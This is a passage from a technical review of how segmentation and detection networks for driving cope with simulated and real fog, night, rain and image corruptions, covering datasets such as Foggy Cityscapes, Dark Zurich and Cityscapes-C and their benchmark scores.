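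Visibility is the greatest distance at which $t$ is still at least 0.05, which works out as $2.996/\beta$, or about 150 m in this case. Fog by definition means visibility below 1 km, so $\beta$ must be at least about 0.003. Sakaridis and colleagues used five densities:

| β (per metre) | Visibility | Light kept at 50 m | Light kept at 100 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 78% | 61% |
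| 0.01 | 300 m | 61% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% | 14% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 22% | 5% |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 5% | 0.2% |

The model assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that $L$ is the same across the image. Real fog is patchy, so the first assumption is only roughly true. The second generally holds only in daytime, because street lamps and headlights light up the fog unevenly at night.

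### Depth errors and Foggy Cityscapes

The formula needs a distance for every pixel. Cityscapes has pairs of images from two side-by-side cameras, and a matching algorithm can estimate distance from the offset between them. But these estimates have large holes and gross errors. If the algorithm places a truck at 50 m when it is really 100 m away, the truck keeps 37% of its light instead of 14% and seems to stand in a gap in the fog.

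To repair the distances, Sakaridis and colleagues first threw out any pixel whose colour differed too much from that of its supposed match in the other image. They then divided the image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a flat surface to each patch that had enough valid distances. Each remaining patch was given the surface of a nearby patch with a similar colour. Finally, they smoothed the transmission values, using the clear image as a guide so that the fog would change abruptly at the edges of objects.

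The repair also matters for training. Dilation10, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, scored 34.9 mIoU on real fog. Further training on computed fog raised this to 36.2 when holes in the distance data were filled crudely, 36.8 with the full repair but no final smoothing, and 37.8 with the complete method. More than half of the gain therefore came from getting the distances right.

These gains depended on gradually lowering the learning rate during training. With a constant learning rate, even the best fog gave a score of 34.4, slightly below the original network's.

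Most Cityscapes scenes have strong sunlight, and computed fog over sharp shadows doesn't look much like real fog. So Sakaridis and colleagues went through the 3,475 finely labelled training and validation images and kept only those where the sky was overcast and the pixel used to estimate the fog colour was actually sky. That left 498 training images and 52 validation images. They also added fog to all 20,000 roughly labelled images without filtering them, which brought Foggy Cityscapes to 20,550 images.

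### Foggy Driving

The real test set, Foggy Driving, has 101 images. Sakaridis and colleagues took 51 of them around Zurich with a mobile phone and found the other 50 on the web. They labelled 33 of the 101 images finely and 68 coarsely, using the 19 Cityscapes classes. The images contain just over 500 vehicles and almost 300 people.

Dilation10's score of 37.8 on these images is an average over all 19 classes. The gain was larger over the ten classes that are common in Foggy Driving, where the average rose from 52.4 to 57.4. Training on light and medium fog ($\beta$ of 0.005 and 0.01) gave scores of 37.6 and 37.8, while training on dense fog ($\beta$ of 0.02) gave 36.1. Sakaridis and colleagues concluded that Foggy Driving consists mostly of light or medium fog.

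They then repeated the experiment with RefineNet, a newer network, and this time also used the 20,000 roughly labelled images. They ran a clear-weather network on the clear versions and used its predictions as labels for the foggy versions. This works because the two versions match pixel for pixel, whereas a real foggy image never matches a clear one that closely. RefineNet scored 44.3 without fog training, 46.3 after training on the 498 selected images and 49.7 after adding the other 20,000.

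PSPNet, another network trained on Cityscapes and among the best of its time, scored 24.0 on Foggy Driving in an early trial. That was 20 points below RefineNet, so a network that did well on clear images could evidently still do poorly in fog.

Object detection improved only for cars. Sakaridis and colleagues trained the detector Fast R-CNN on light simulated fog and tested it on the 33 finely labelled images. Average precision for cars rose from 30.5 to 35.3, but for people it stayed at 10.3.

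They also tried the reverse, removing fog from the test images. With three dehazing methods, the untrained Dilation10 scored 34.7, 29.9 and 29.3, against 34.9 without dehazing. Dehazing the training images as well raised the scores to between 36.6 and 37.4, still slightly below those from training directly on the foggy images, though one method reached 38.3 when the training fog was light. Adding fog requires only a distance and a formula, but removing it requires guessing the clear scene, and wrong guesses produce artefacts. People recruited online to pick the image more suitable for safe driving didn't reliably prefer the dehazed versions either.

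Foggy Driving has no labelled training images and no clear images of the same places, so there is no oracle and no way to tell how much of RefineNet's low score comes from the fog and how much from phone cameras, web images and unfamiliar streets. The gains from training on simulated fog are easier to interpret. The simulated images still show German streets through the Cityscapes camera, so the gains came either from the fog or simply from more training.

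### Foggy Zurich and training in steps

*Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) introduced a second real dataset, Foggy Zurich, because most of the dense-fog images in Foggy Driving had only coarse labels. It has 3,808 images, recorded with a GoPro behind the windscreen on drives in and around Zurich. At first only 16 had labels. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2019) raised this to 40, all in dense fog and finely labelled.

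The remaining images were useful for training. Dense computed fog reduces visibility about as much as dense real fog, but it has artefacts. Light real fog has the uneven structure of the real thing, and a network can still label it fairly well. The method in both papers, CMAda, combines the two:

1. Compute fog at several densities and train a small network to estimate $\beta$ from an image.
2. Use this network to rank the real foggy images from light to dense.
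3. Train the segmentation network on light computed fog, with the Cityscapes labels.
4. Run it on the lightest real images and keep its predictions as labels.
5. Train it again on denser computed fog together with those light real images.

The 2019 version can repeat the last two steps at another fog density. It also thickens the light real fog before training on it. The distances in these images are unknown, so Dai and colleagues assumed one average transmission for the whole image, estimated from the fog density and typical distances in Cityscapes. If the average transmission is 0.8 and the target is 0.6, every pixel keeps three quarters of its value and the fog colour supplies the rest. This adds the same proportion of fog colour to a nearby car as to a distant house, which isn't realistic.

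Dai and colleagues also improved the computed fog. The original smoothing used the clear image as its guide and could carry a wall's texture into the fog. They added the Cityscapes labels as a second guide, which keeps the fog sharper at boundaries between objects, such as a pedestrian and the building behind.

Comparison scores for both real datasets appear in Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026), in *LiDSeg*, which presents a newer method for fog, rain, snow and night:

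| Method | Trained on unlabelled Foggy Zurich images | Foggy Zurich mIoU | Foggy Driving mIoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefineNet, source-only | No | 34.6 | 44.3 |
| CMAda, two stages | Yes | 43.4 | 49.9 |
| CMAda, three stages | Yes | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| LiDSeg with BiSeNetV2 | No | 53.5 | 50.4 |
| LiDSeg with STDC1 | No | 53.4 | 52.4 |

On Foggy Driving, CMAda scored barely higher than the 49.7 that RefineNet had reached in 2017 with simulated fog alone, so thousands of real foggy images added almost nothing for mostly light fog. On Foggy Zurich, CMAda gained 12.2 points over the source-only network, 3.4 of them from the third stage. Real images may well help more when the fog is dense. But the unlabelled images come from the same city and camera as the 40 test images, so part of the gain may be adaptation to Zurich.

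Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, used synthetic streets as well as synthetic fog. Their dataset, Foggy Synscapes, has 25,000 foggy scenes. The renderer provides the exact distance of every pixel, so the depth maps have no holes to repair. Despite the artificial look of the streets, they report better results on real fog around Zurich than earlier approaches, and even better results when they combined their images with the earlier training data.

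### What LiDSeg adds in 2026

LiDSeg adds a small branch to an existing segmentation network. During training on Foggy Cityscapes, this branch also reconstructs the clear image from the foggy one, which should help it learn features that remain useful in fog. Leta and colleagues then discard the part that produces the clear image and feed only the features into the segmentation network. The result is small enough to run in real time on hardware suited to a car.

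They first measured how much other networks lose in dense computed fog ($\beta$ of 0.02):

| Network | Clear Cityscapes mIoU | Dense computed fog mIoU | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1 | 54.2 | 14.9 |
| DDRNet-23s | 77.8 | 56.1 | 21.7 |
| STDC1 | 71.8 | 56.1 | 15.7 |
| PIDNet-L | 74.0 | 58.9 | 15.1 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 79.6 | 61.6 | 18.0 |
| SegFormer | 81.0 | 62.3 | 18.7 |
| Mask2Former | 83.5 | 70.8 | 12.7 |
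| FreD-ViT | 82.8 | 74.8 | 8.0 |
| Four networks with LiDSeg | 76.7 to 76.9 | 74.1 to 74.3 | 2.5 to 2.8 |

DDRNet-23s is the best of the first four networks on clear images and loses the most in fog. Mask2Former and FreD-ViT are much larger, with over 100 million parameters each, and lose less in fog. FreD-ViT was also designed for bad weather.

To check that the gain doesn't simply come from a bigger network or more fog in training, Leta and colleagues widened BiSeNetV2 to the size of the LiDSeg version and trained it on the same computed fog. The widened network still lost 13.5 points in dense fog, which is puzzling because networks trained on computed fog in the 2017 experiments kept fairly stable scores up to the density they had trained on. The control may have been poorly tuned, in which case LiDSeg's advantage over ordinary fog training is smaller than it looks. Oddly, four networks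 with 5 to 40 million parameters also end up within 0.2 points of one another.

The scores on real fog are more informative because LiDSeg's training data included no real foggy images. LiDSeg beats three-stage CMAda by almost 7 points on Foggy Zurich and by up to 2.6 on Foggy Driving. But the comparison doesn't include BiSeNetV2 or STDC1 without LiDSeg, so newer networks and training methods could explain part of the lead.

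LiDSeg's scores are also more than 20 points lower in real fog than in dense computed fog, where the problem looks almost solved. Foggy Zurich differs from Foggy Cityscapes in its streets, camera and fog, and the scores don't show which difference matters most. Rare classes also have a large influence in a set of 40 images. If one or two buses change the score for their class by 38 points, mIoU changes by two points.

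### Night and the use of twilight

The fog formula doesn't work for night scenes, where parts of the image are underexposed, the sensor adds noise, moving objects blur, and lamps and headlights produce patterns of light that don't exist by day. Early work on night segmentation therefore relied more on real recordings.

Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Dark Model Adaptation*, compiled 35,000 road images taken from daytime through twilight into the night. They adapted a daytime network to night by way of twilight, using progressively darker images and no night labels. These images were easier to sort than fog images, because the time of capture is enough to tell how dark it was. For testing, they labelled 50 night images with coarse outlines, a set known as Nighttime Driving.

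Dark Zurich added daytime images that can be used to check what a dark image shows. Its first version appeared in *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019), with 151 labelled night images. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool presented the full version, with 201, in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020). They drove several loops through separate parts of Zurich with a GoPro on the car, repeating each loop on the same day in daylight, at twilight and at night. They then used GPS to match every dark image with its correspondence, the daytime image taken nearest to the same spot.

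The validation images come from one loop and the test images from another, so neither set shares streets with the training data. The other loops contain 3,041 daytime, 2,920 twilight and 2,416 night images, all unlabelled.

### From day to night in two steps

The 2019 adaptation method, GCMA, and its 2020 successor, MGCDA, both start from RefineNet trained on Cityscapes. They use CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another, to make Cityscapes images look like twilight or night. The translated images keep their original labels.

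In the first step, RefineNet labels the real daytime images from Zurich, then trains on them together with Cityscapes images in twilight style. In the second step, the resulting network labels the real twilight images and continues training on them together with Cityscapes images in night style. The segmentation network never trains on real night images, which are used only to train CycleGAN to produce the night style.

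Mistakes in the twilight labels would carry over into the final network, so Sakaridis and colleagues use the daytime images to correct them. They run the daytime network on the matching daytime image, shift its predictions to line up with the twilight image, and blend them with the twilight labels. GCMA aligns the predictions by colour, which tends to erase small objects like traffic signs. MGCDA estimates the distances in the daytime image and how the camera moved between the two shots, then calculates where each pixel should end up. For 1,852 of the 2,920 twilight images, it found too few matching points to do this, so it used GCMA's method instead.

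The blending depends on how confident each prediction is. If the twilight prediction for a pixel has confidence $F_z$ and the daytime prediction $F_1$, the daytime prediction gets the weight

$$\frac{\alpha F_1}{F_z + \alpha F_1}$$

where $\alpha$ is normally 0.6. With confidences of 0.4 at twilight and 0.9 by day, the daytime prediction gets 57% of the weight. A car parked there at noon may have left by evening, so $\alpha$ drops to 0.3 where one image appears to show something movable and the other gives it little support. The daytime weight in the example then falls to 40%.

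### Labelling what is too dark to see

The daytime images also improved the test labels. An annotator first saw only the night image and marked every region she could identify beyond doubt. The rest were the invalid regions. She then used the daytime image of the same place to label as much of them as she could, leaving a margin around uncertain boundaries because the two viewpoints differ slightly. Anything she still couldn't identify stayed unlabelled and doesn't count in the scores.

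The 201 images have 366.8 million labelled pixels, about 88% of the total. About a quarter of these, 90.2 million, are marked invalid, meaning that a person couldn't identify them from the night image alone. Different annotators labelled 20 of the images a second time, and the two sets of labels matched on class for 93.5% of the pixels and on validity for 95%.

Night labels made without a daytime image can be very poor. BDD100K has 345 finely labelled night images, more than Dark Zurich, but Sakaridis and colleagues found severe errors in about 70% of them. For example, annotators had often labelled black sky as building. Only 87 images were free of obvious mistakes.

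### Uncertainty-aware IoU

Ordinary IoU forces a network to name a class for every pixel, even one that no person could identify. Sakaridis and colleagues proposed uncertainty-aware IoU (UIoU), which also accepts "invalid" as an answer. A true invalid (TI) is a pixel that the network declares invalid and that the annotator also marked as invalid. A false invalid (FI) is one that the network declares invalid although the annotator could identify it. For each class,

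$$\text{UIoU} = \frac{TP + TI}{TP + TI + FP + FN + FI}$$

Suppose a sidewalk covers 100 pixels of a night image, of which a person can identify 60 and the other 40 are too dark. A network labels 50 of the visible pixels and 10 of the dark ones correctly, and labels 20 pixels of road as sidewalk. A more cautious version marks 36 sidewalk pixels as invalid: 30 dark ones it would have got wrong and six visible ones it would have got right.

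| | Names a class for every pixel | Declares 36 pixels invalid | Declares the whole image invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True positives | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| True invalids | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| False positives | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| False negatives | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| False invalids | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| UIoU | 50% | 70% | 40% |

The first column is the same as ordinary IoU. The second is better because most of the pixels the network declared invalid really were too dark. The third shows that declaring every pixel invalid doesn't improve the score.

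Each prediction comes with a confidence, and pixels below a chosen threshold count as invalid, so the network doesn't need a separate class for them. All four networks that Sakaridis and colleagues tested with such thresholds improved by about 2 to 3 points at their best threshold, although none had trained on invalid regions. Their confidence was therefore at least somewhat lower where the image was unreadable. MGCDA was slightly ahead of GCMA at low thresholds but clearly behind at high ones, because its confidence was lower in regions that people could identify.

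The measure gives a true invalid the same credit as a correct label. This is generous for a car, because marking an area as unreadable doesn't indicate whether there is a person in it. But a true invalid is much better than a confident wrong answer, because the car can slow down.

### Night scores then and now

These are the ordinary mIoU scores from 2020, which include invalid pixels that have labels. DMAda is Dai and Van Gool's twilight method.

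| Network | Dark Zurich test (151 images) | Nighttime Driving (50) | BDD100K night (87) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefineNet, source-only | 28.5 | 31.5 | 26.6 |
| DMAda | 32.1 | 36.1 | 28.3 |
| GCMA | 42.0 | 45.6 | 33.2 |
| MGCDA | 42.5 | 49.4 | 34.9 |

MGCDA improved on the source-only network by 14.0 points on Dark Zurich, 17.9 on Nighttime Driving and 8.3 on BDD100K. It had no training images from the last two datasets, so it learned more than the look of Dark Zurich. The gain on BDD100K may be smaller because that dataset shows American streets, which the training data don't cover.

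Three general-purpose methods that adapted directly from day to night only slightly improved another network, DeepLab-v2, raising its score on Dark Zurich from 28.8 to between 29.7 and 30.8. The sky was a large part of the problem. Two of these methods scored 2.0 and 1.1 IoU on sky, and DMAda scored 0.4. GCMA scored 32.1 on sky, still very low for a class that is among the easiest by day. Vegetation improved from 49.4 with DMAda to 64.8 with GCMA.

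Sakaridis and colleagues also took MGCDA apart to see where its gain came from:

| Training on top of source-only RefineNet | Dark Zurich test mIoU |
| --- | --- |
| None | 28.5 |
| Straight to night, in one step | 33.6 |
| The same with twilight data mixed in | 34.0 |
| Day to twilight to night, in two steps | 38.2 |
| Two steps, twilight labels corrected as in GCMA | 40.3 |
| Two steps, twilight labels corrected as in MGCDA | 42.5 |

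Twilight images thus helped very little until training moved from day through twilight to night. A much simpler method did nearly as well as the full procedure. RefineNet scored 40.2 when trained in a single step on only Cityscapes images that CycleGAN had converted to night style. That result required CycleGAN to learn from whole images, since learning from small crops lowered the score to 37.1. Artificial night therefore accounts for 11.7 points of the full procedure's 14.0-point gain. The real daytime and twilight images, their order and the corrected labels together add the other 2.3. Real night recordings were still necessary because CycleGAN had to learn from them.

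Sakaridis and colleagues also tried translating in the other direction, using CycleGAN to turn the night test images into daytime images. The unadapted RefineNet's score fell from 28.5 to 7.2 on these images. Three methods of brightening the images or raising their contrast also lowered the score, to between 17.9 and 23.0. As with fog, degrading the training images worked better than enhancing the test images.

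A car on a familiar route could also use daytime images while driving. With the matching daytime image at test time, MGCDA's score rose from 42.5 to 44.1 and DMAda's from 32.1 to 34.8.

*Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports a score of 59.3 on Nighttime Driving, about 10 points above MGCDA. Its method, HeuSCM, pastes parts of labelled Cityscapes images into unlabelled Dark Zurich images during training. A second network chooses which classes to paste, based on how well the segmentation network is learning each one.

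| Adaptation method | Dark Zurich validation (50 images) | Nighttime Driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAFormer | 37.1 | 54.0 |
| HRDA | 42.1 | 54.1 |
| InforMS, built on HRDA | 52.5 | 58.5 |
| HeuSCM, built on HRDA | 52.8 | 59.3 |

Wang and colleagues call both HeuSCM results the state of the art. Its 52.8 on Dark Zurich is for the 50 validation images, so it isn't comparable with MGCDA's 42.5 on the 151 test images. Its lead of 0.3 points over InforMS on those 50 images is also too small to mean much. On Nighttime Driving, DAFormer, a newer general-purpose network and training method, scores 4.6 points more than MGCDA, and HeuSCM scores 5.3 more than DAFormer. A little under half of HeuSCM's gain over MGCDA had therefore already been achieved by a general-purpose method.

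## Simulated corruption benchmarks for driving images, from 2019

Making Foggy Cityscapes took a lot of work because the fog formula needs a distance for every pixel. Many later tests use simulations that take much less work because they need only the image. These simulations come from image classification, where a network names the main object in a photograph. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines 15 simulated corruptions with five severities each. It applies all 75 versions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and calls the result ImageNet-C.

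### The 15 common corruptions

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG | Flat lighting, local stretching, low resolution, compression |

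Four more corruptions are for trying out a method before the final test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturate (stronger or weaker colours).

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on any of the 15 corruptions. They cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur didn't prepare a network for other kinds, so a good score on familiar corruptions would overstate how robust the network is. Sakaridis and colleagues, by contrast, made Foggy Cityscapes largely for training.

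### How the code makes weather

Each corruption is a few lines of code. The Python package yamle contains an adapted copy of this code, and the settings below are the ones it lists for images larger than 64 pixels.

The fog function generates a random cloudy pattern with values from 0 to 1 and mixes it into the image. If the brightest pixel in the image has the value 1, the calculation is

$$I = \frac{J + cP}{1 + c} = J\cdot t + P\cdot(1-t), \qquad t = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

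where $J$ is the clear pixel, $P$ is the pattern at that pixel and $c$ rises from 1.5 to 3 with severity. This has the same form as the optical model behind Foggy Cityscapes, but the wrong part varies. In the optical model, $t$ falls with distance and the fog has one colour throughout. Here $t$ is the same for every pixel and the colour of the fog varies from place to place.

The common fog therefore ignores depth. At severity 1, every pixel keeps 40% of its light. In real fog with 150 m visibility, that would be right for an object 46 m away, but the code applies the same 40% to the road just in front of the car. The simulated fog darkens the image where the pattern is dark. Severities 3 and 4 have the same $c$ and differ only in how rough the pattern is.

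For snow, the code creates random specks, enlarges them, drops the faint ones and smears the rest into streaks. It also blends a pale grey copy of the image into the original. A dark road pixel at 20% of full brightness rises to 32% at severity 1 and 47% at severity 5, before the code adds any flakes. This whitening affects the sky, road and pedestrians, but the code doesn't put snow on the ground. Kerbs and lane markings become paler, whereas real snow may hide them.

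The frost corruption lays a photograph of ice crystals over the image. At severity 5, the code adds 75% of the frost photograph's pixel values to 60% of the original's. The result looks more like an iced-up windscreen than a frosty road.

The brightness corruption adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it always lightens the image, which is roughly the opposite of night. At severity 5, every pixel that started at 0.5 or above reaches the maximum. Gaussian noise is closer to night conditions, since Hendrycks and Dietterich associate it with low light, but none of the 15 corruptions is designed to darken an image or add headlight glare.

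### Scores for corrupted images

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network. The average of these ratios over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). The relative mCE first subtracts each network's error on clean images, to measure how much the corruption increases the error. ResNet-50, a later network, has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images only because it makes far fewer on clean ones.

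Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, adapted both measures to segmentation. They use the degradation $D = 1 - \text{mIoU}$ instead of the error rate. For corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption degradation is

$$\text{CD}_c = \frac{\sum_{s} D_{s,c}}{\sum_{s} D^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}$$

where the reference is a network with the small MobileNet-V2 backbone. (A backbone is the part of a network that extracts features from the image.) The relative version, rCD, subtracts the clean degradation from each term.

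CD and rCD can disagree. Under frost, mIoU falls from 78.6 on clean images to 20.2 with the Xception-71 backbone, and from 72.0 to 17.3 with MobileNet-V2, the reference. Xception-71 therefore has a CD of 96%, slightly better than the reference, and an rCD of 107%, slightly worse.

For object detection, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, use a plain average, the mean performance under corruption (mPC), and its ratio to the clean score, the relative performance under corruption (rPC):

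$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s}, \qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $P$ is average precision. Every corruption has the same weight, so the four weather corruptions, one of which is brightness, account for only 4/15 of the mPC. A detector could improve its mPC considerably without getting any better in fog or snow.

### Cityscapes-C and training on paintings

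Michaelis and colleagues applied the 15 corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images and called the result Cityscapes-C. The original code handled only square images of fixed sizes, so they first rewrote it to accept any shape. They also made corrupted versions of PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs.

The detector Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes has many small objects.

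They then tried to make the detector more robust by using a style-transfer network to repaint each training image with the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Cars and people keep their shapes but lose their normal texture, so the detector can't rely on texture as much.

| Faster R-CNN trained on | Clean Cityscapes AP | mPC | rPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary images | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
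| Repainted images | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

Training on both original and repainted images raised the score on corrupted images by 41% and barely lowered the score on clean ones. Training only on repainted images gave the highest rPC (the corrupted score divided by the clean score), but mostly because the clean score was so low, so choosing a detector by rPC alone would lead to the wrong choice.

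Michaelis and colleagues also tested this training on real weather and light in BDD100K. For each weather condition they used 725 test images.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With repainted images added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 27.8 | 27.7 |
| Rainy | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Snowy | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| Day | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Night | 21.5 | 22.5 |

The gains in rain, snow and darkness are between 0.4 and 1.0 points, compared with 5.0 on Cityscapes-C. The rain results are weak evidence either way, because many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road. On Foggy Cityscapes at its densest setting ($\beta$ of 0.02), the same training raised the score from 18.7 to 26.2. Repainting thus helped far more with simulated degradations than with real ones, although scores had also dropped less on BDD100K, so there was less to recover.

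### Which network designs helped

On COCO, Michaelis and colleagues found that a stronger backbone raised the clean and corrupted scores by about the same amount. The largest backbone they tried with Faster R-CNN added 5.0 points on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. More elaborate heads, the parts that turn features into boxes, left the rPC at about 50%. The researchers concluded that a better head can't recover much once a corruption has damaged the features.

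Kamann and Rother tested 12 segmentation networks, six of them versions of DeepLabv3+ with different backbones, on 19 corruptions. They took 16 from ImageNet-C, including its extra ones, but found the ImageNet-C corruptions rather unrealistic and added three of their own. The first is camera noise that is stronger in dark pixels. The second is lens blur, called PSF blur, which they calculated with optical design software and which increases towards the edges of the image. The third is lens distortion, which bends straight lines.

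They also changed one part of DeepLabv3+ at a time and retrained it on clean images. These are some results for Xception-71 on Cityscapes:

| DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71 | Clean mIoU | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | JPEG | Snow | Fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 78.6 | 14.9 | 60.9 | 40.2 | 18.8 | 64.1 |
| Without atrous convolutions | 77.9 | 7.7 | 57.9 | 40.7 | 18.2 | 61.1 |
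| With a Dense Prediction Cell | 78.8 | 7.3 | 59.4 | 32.0 | 14.4 | 64.0 |
| Without the long-range link | 77.9 | 13.9 | 63.2 | 36.1 | 16.9 | 64.3 |

An atrous convolution is a filter that samples pixels spaced apart, so it covers a wider area. Kamann and Rother suggest that this helps against blur because neighbouring pixels in a blurred image are nearly the same, so spacing out the samples captures more information.

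An automatic search for the highest score on clean images produced the Dense Prediction Cell, a module that combines features at several scales. It gains 0.2 points on clean images but loses 8.2 under JPEG compression and 4.4 in snow, which suggests that the search overfitted to clean images. The long-range link, which passes early features directly to a later stage, improves results under JPEG compression but slightly worsens them under defocus blur.

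None of these changes makes much difference in fog, and the network still performs poorly in snow with any of them. The backbone matters more. In fog, DeepLabv3+ scores 47.4 with MobileNet-V2, 55.9 with ResNet-50 and 64.1 with Xception-71.

Kamann and Rother speculate that Xception backbones rely more on shape and less on texture. *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers* (2020) builds on this idea by training segmentation networks to rely more on shape.

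*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, and ranks each by its lowest score under any corruption. Segmentation models with transformer backbones, which relate distant parts of an image to each other directly, did significantly better than those with convolutional backbones. InternImage held up best of the segmentation models, but its score still fell a lot. Over the years, scores on clean images had risen faster than scores on corrupted ones. Most of this analysis used images of everyday scenes rather than streets.

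### Rendering rain

Rain isn't among the 15 corruptions. It is harder to compute than fog because drops fall through the scene, bend light and reflect it. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) adds rain to clear driving images in three steps. A particle simulator computes the position of each drop, a second step estimates the lighting in the scene, and an optical model calculates how each drop looks in that light. The user can choose how much rain falls.

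Halder and colleagues rendered rain that study participants judged 40% more realistic than earlier simulations. Adding this rain to KITTI and Cityscapes images lowered detection scores by about 15% and segmentation scores by about 60%.

Further training on rendered rain also improved existing networks' performance in rain on nuScenes, by 15% for detection and 35% for segmentation. These gains are relative, so 35% could mean a rise from 20 to 27 mIoU. This result is still stronger evidence than the user study, because rendered rain can look real to people without affecting a network in the way real rain does.

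*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) extends the work with two other ways of making rain. One uses a network trained to translate clear images into rainy ones, and the other combines this translation with the physical simulation. In a new user study, participants judged the rain up to 73% more realistic than rain from the best earlier method. The paper reports the same approximate losses in detection and segmentation, and a sixfold increase in the error of networks that estimate distance from an image.

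### D-Cityscapes+

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving*, criticise the weather effects that general image-editing tools produce, because the fog and rain don't vary with distance in the scene and the snowflakes are evenly spread and similar in size. They also object that earlier robustness tests left out darkness. Their dataset, D-Cityscapes+, applies 19 degradations to Cityscapes images, or 47 if each severity level is counted separately.

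| Degradation | How D-Cityscapes+ makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Rain | The renderer of Halder and colleagues, at 50, 100 and 200 mm an hour |
| Fog | An improved Foggy Cityscapes, with visibility of 600, 300 and 150 m |
| Snow | Masks of small, medium and large flakes, plus a pale veil |
| Low light | A brightening network run in reverse, which keeps lamps bright |
| Night light | CycleGAN, trained on BDD100K |
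| Extreme light | The night version, darkened further |
| Strong light | The common brightness corruption at severities 1, 3 and 5 |

The other degradations concern the camera: drops or mud on the lens, sensor noise, motion blur, poor focus, compression, too much sharpening and errors in reconstructing colour.

The rain and fog levels have physical units, so a failure at "150 m visibility" is more meaningful to an engineer than one at "severity 3". The rain is very heavy, though, since even 50 mm an hour is a torrential downpour. The snow is more varied than the common version, but it is still only flakes and a veil, with no snow lying on the road.

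Wang and colleagues tested three panoptic segmentation models with several backbones. Drops on the lens and Gaussian noise degraded performance the most, and transformer backbones were again more robust than convolutional ones.

They also looked for image-quality measures that could predict the loss in performance, and found that two, LPIPS and CW-SSIM, correlated strongly with panoptic segmentation performance. Michaelis and colleagues had found simpler measures to be poor predictors. On PASCAL VOC, corruptions that changed the pixel values more tended to do slightly less harm (a correlation of 0.45 between the size of the change and rPC). Fog and brightness alter every pixel but leave edges and local patterns mostly intact, while impulse noise ruins those patterns by altering only a few pixels.

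### Why researchers use simulated tests

Wang and colleagues stress that D-Cityscapes+ has the same number of images for every degradation, as well as exact pairing with clean images. Real collections are very uneven. Wang and colleagues report that only 0.2% of the images in BDD100K are foggy. Michaelis and colleagues had wanted to include real fog in their own tests, but found only 13 foggy images in its validation set.

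Testing at several severity levels can show where a network starts to fail, but researchers often use only part of the scale. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues run Cityscapes-C only at severity 3 in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), because they consider severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong.

They also argue that simulated tests cost less than real ones, but whether they can replace real tests depends on how closely the results agree, which the paper goes on to measure.

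Fursa, Fandi and colleagues (2021), in *Worsening Perception*, add that nobody can schedule real weather or repeat it exactly. They work on autonomous racing cars, where the planning software receives a list of detected objects rather than the camera image. They argue that simulated weather for testing this software doesn't have to look real as long as it disturbs the detector as much as real weather would. Their simulation of water drops and fading light adds less than 8 milliseconds of delay, so it can run on a moving car.

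Hendrycks and Dietterich used a fixed set of corruptions for a more general reason, to stop researchers from picking the ones that suited their method.

### The failures these benchmarks found

Kamann and Rother's results on Cityscapes are the most detailed for driving. The noise scores cover only the three mildest severities, while the other scores cover all available severities.

| Corruption (mIoU) | MobileNet-V2 | Xception-71 | PSPNet | GSCNN |
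| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.0 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 80.9 |
| PSF lens blur | 70.5 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 80.3 |
| Brightness | 51.7 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 75.9 |
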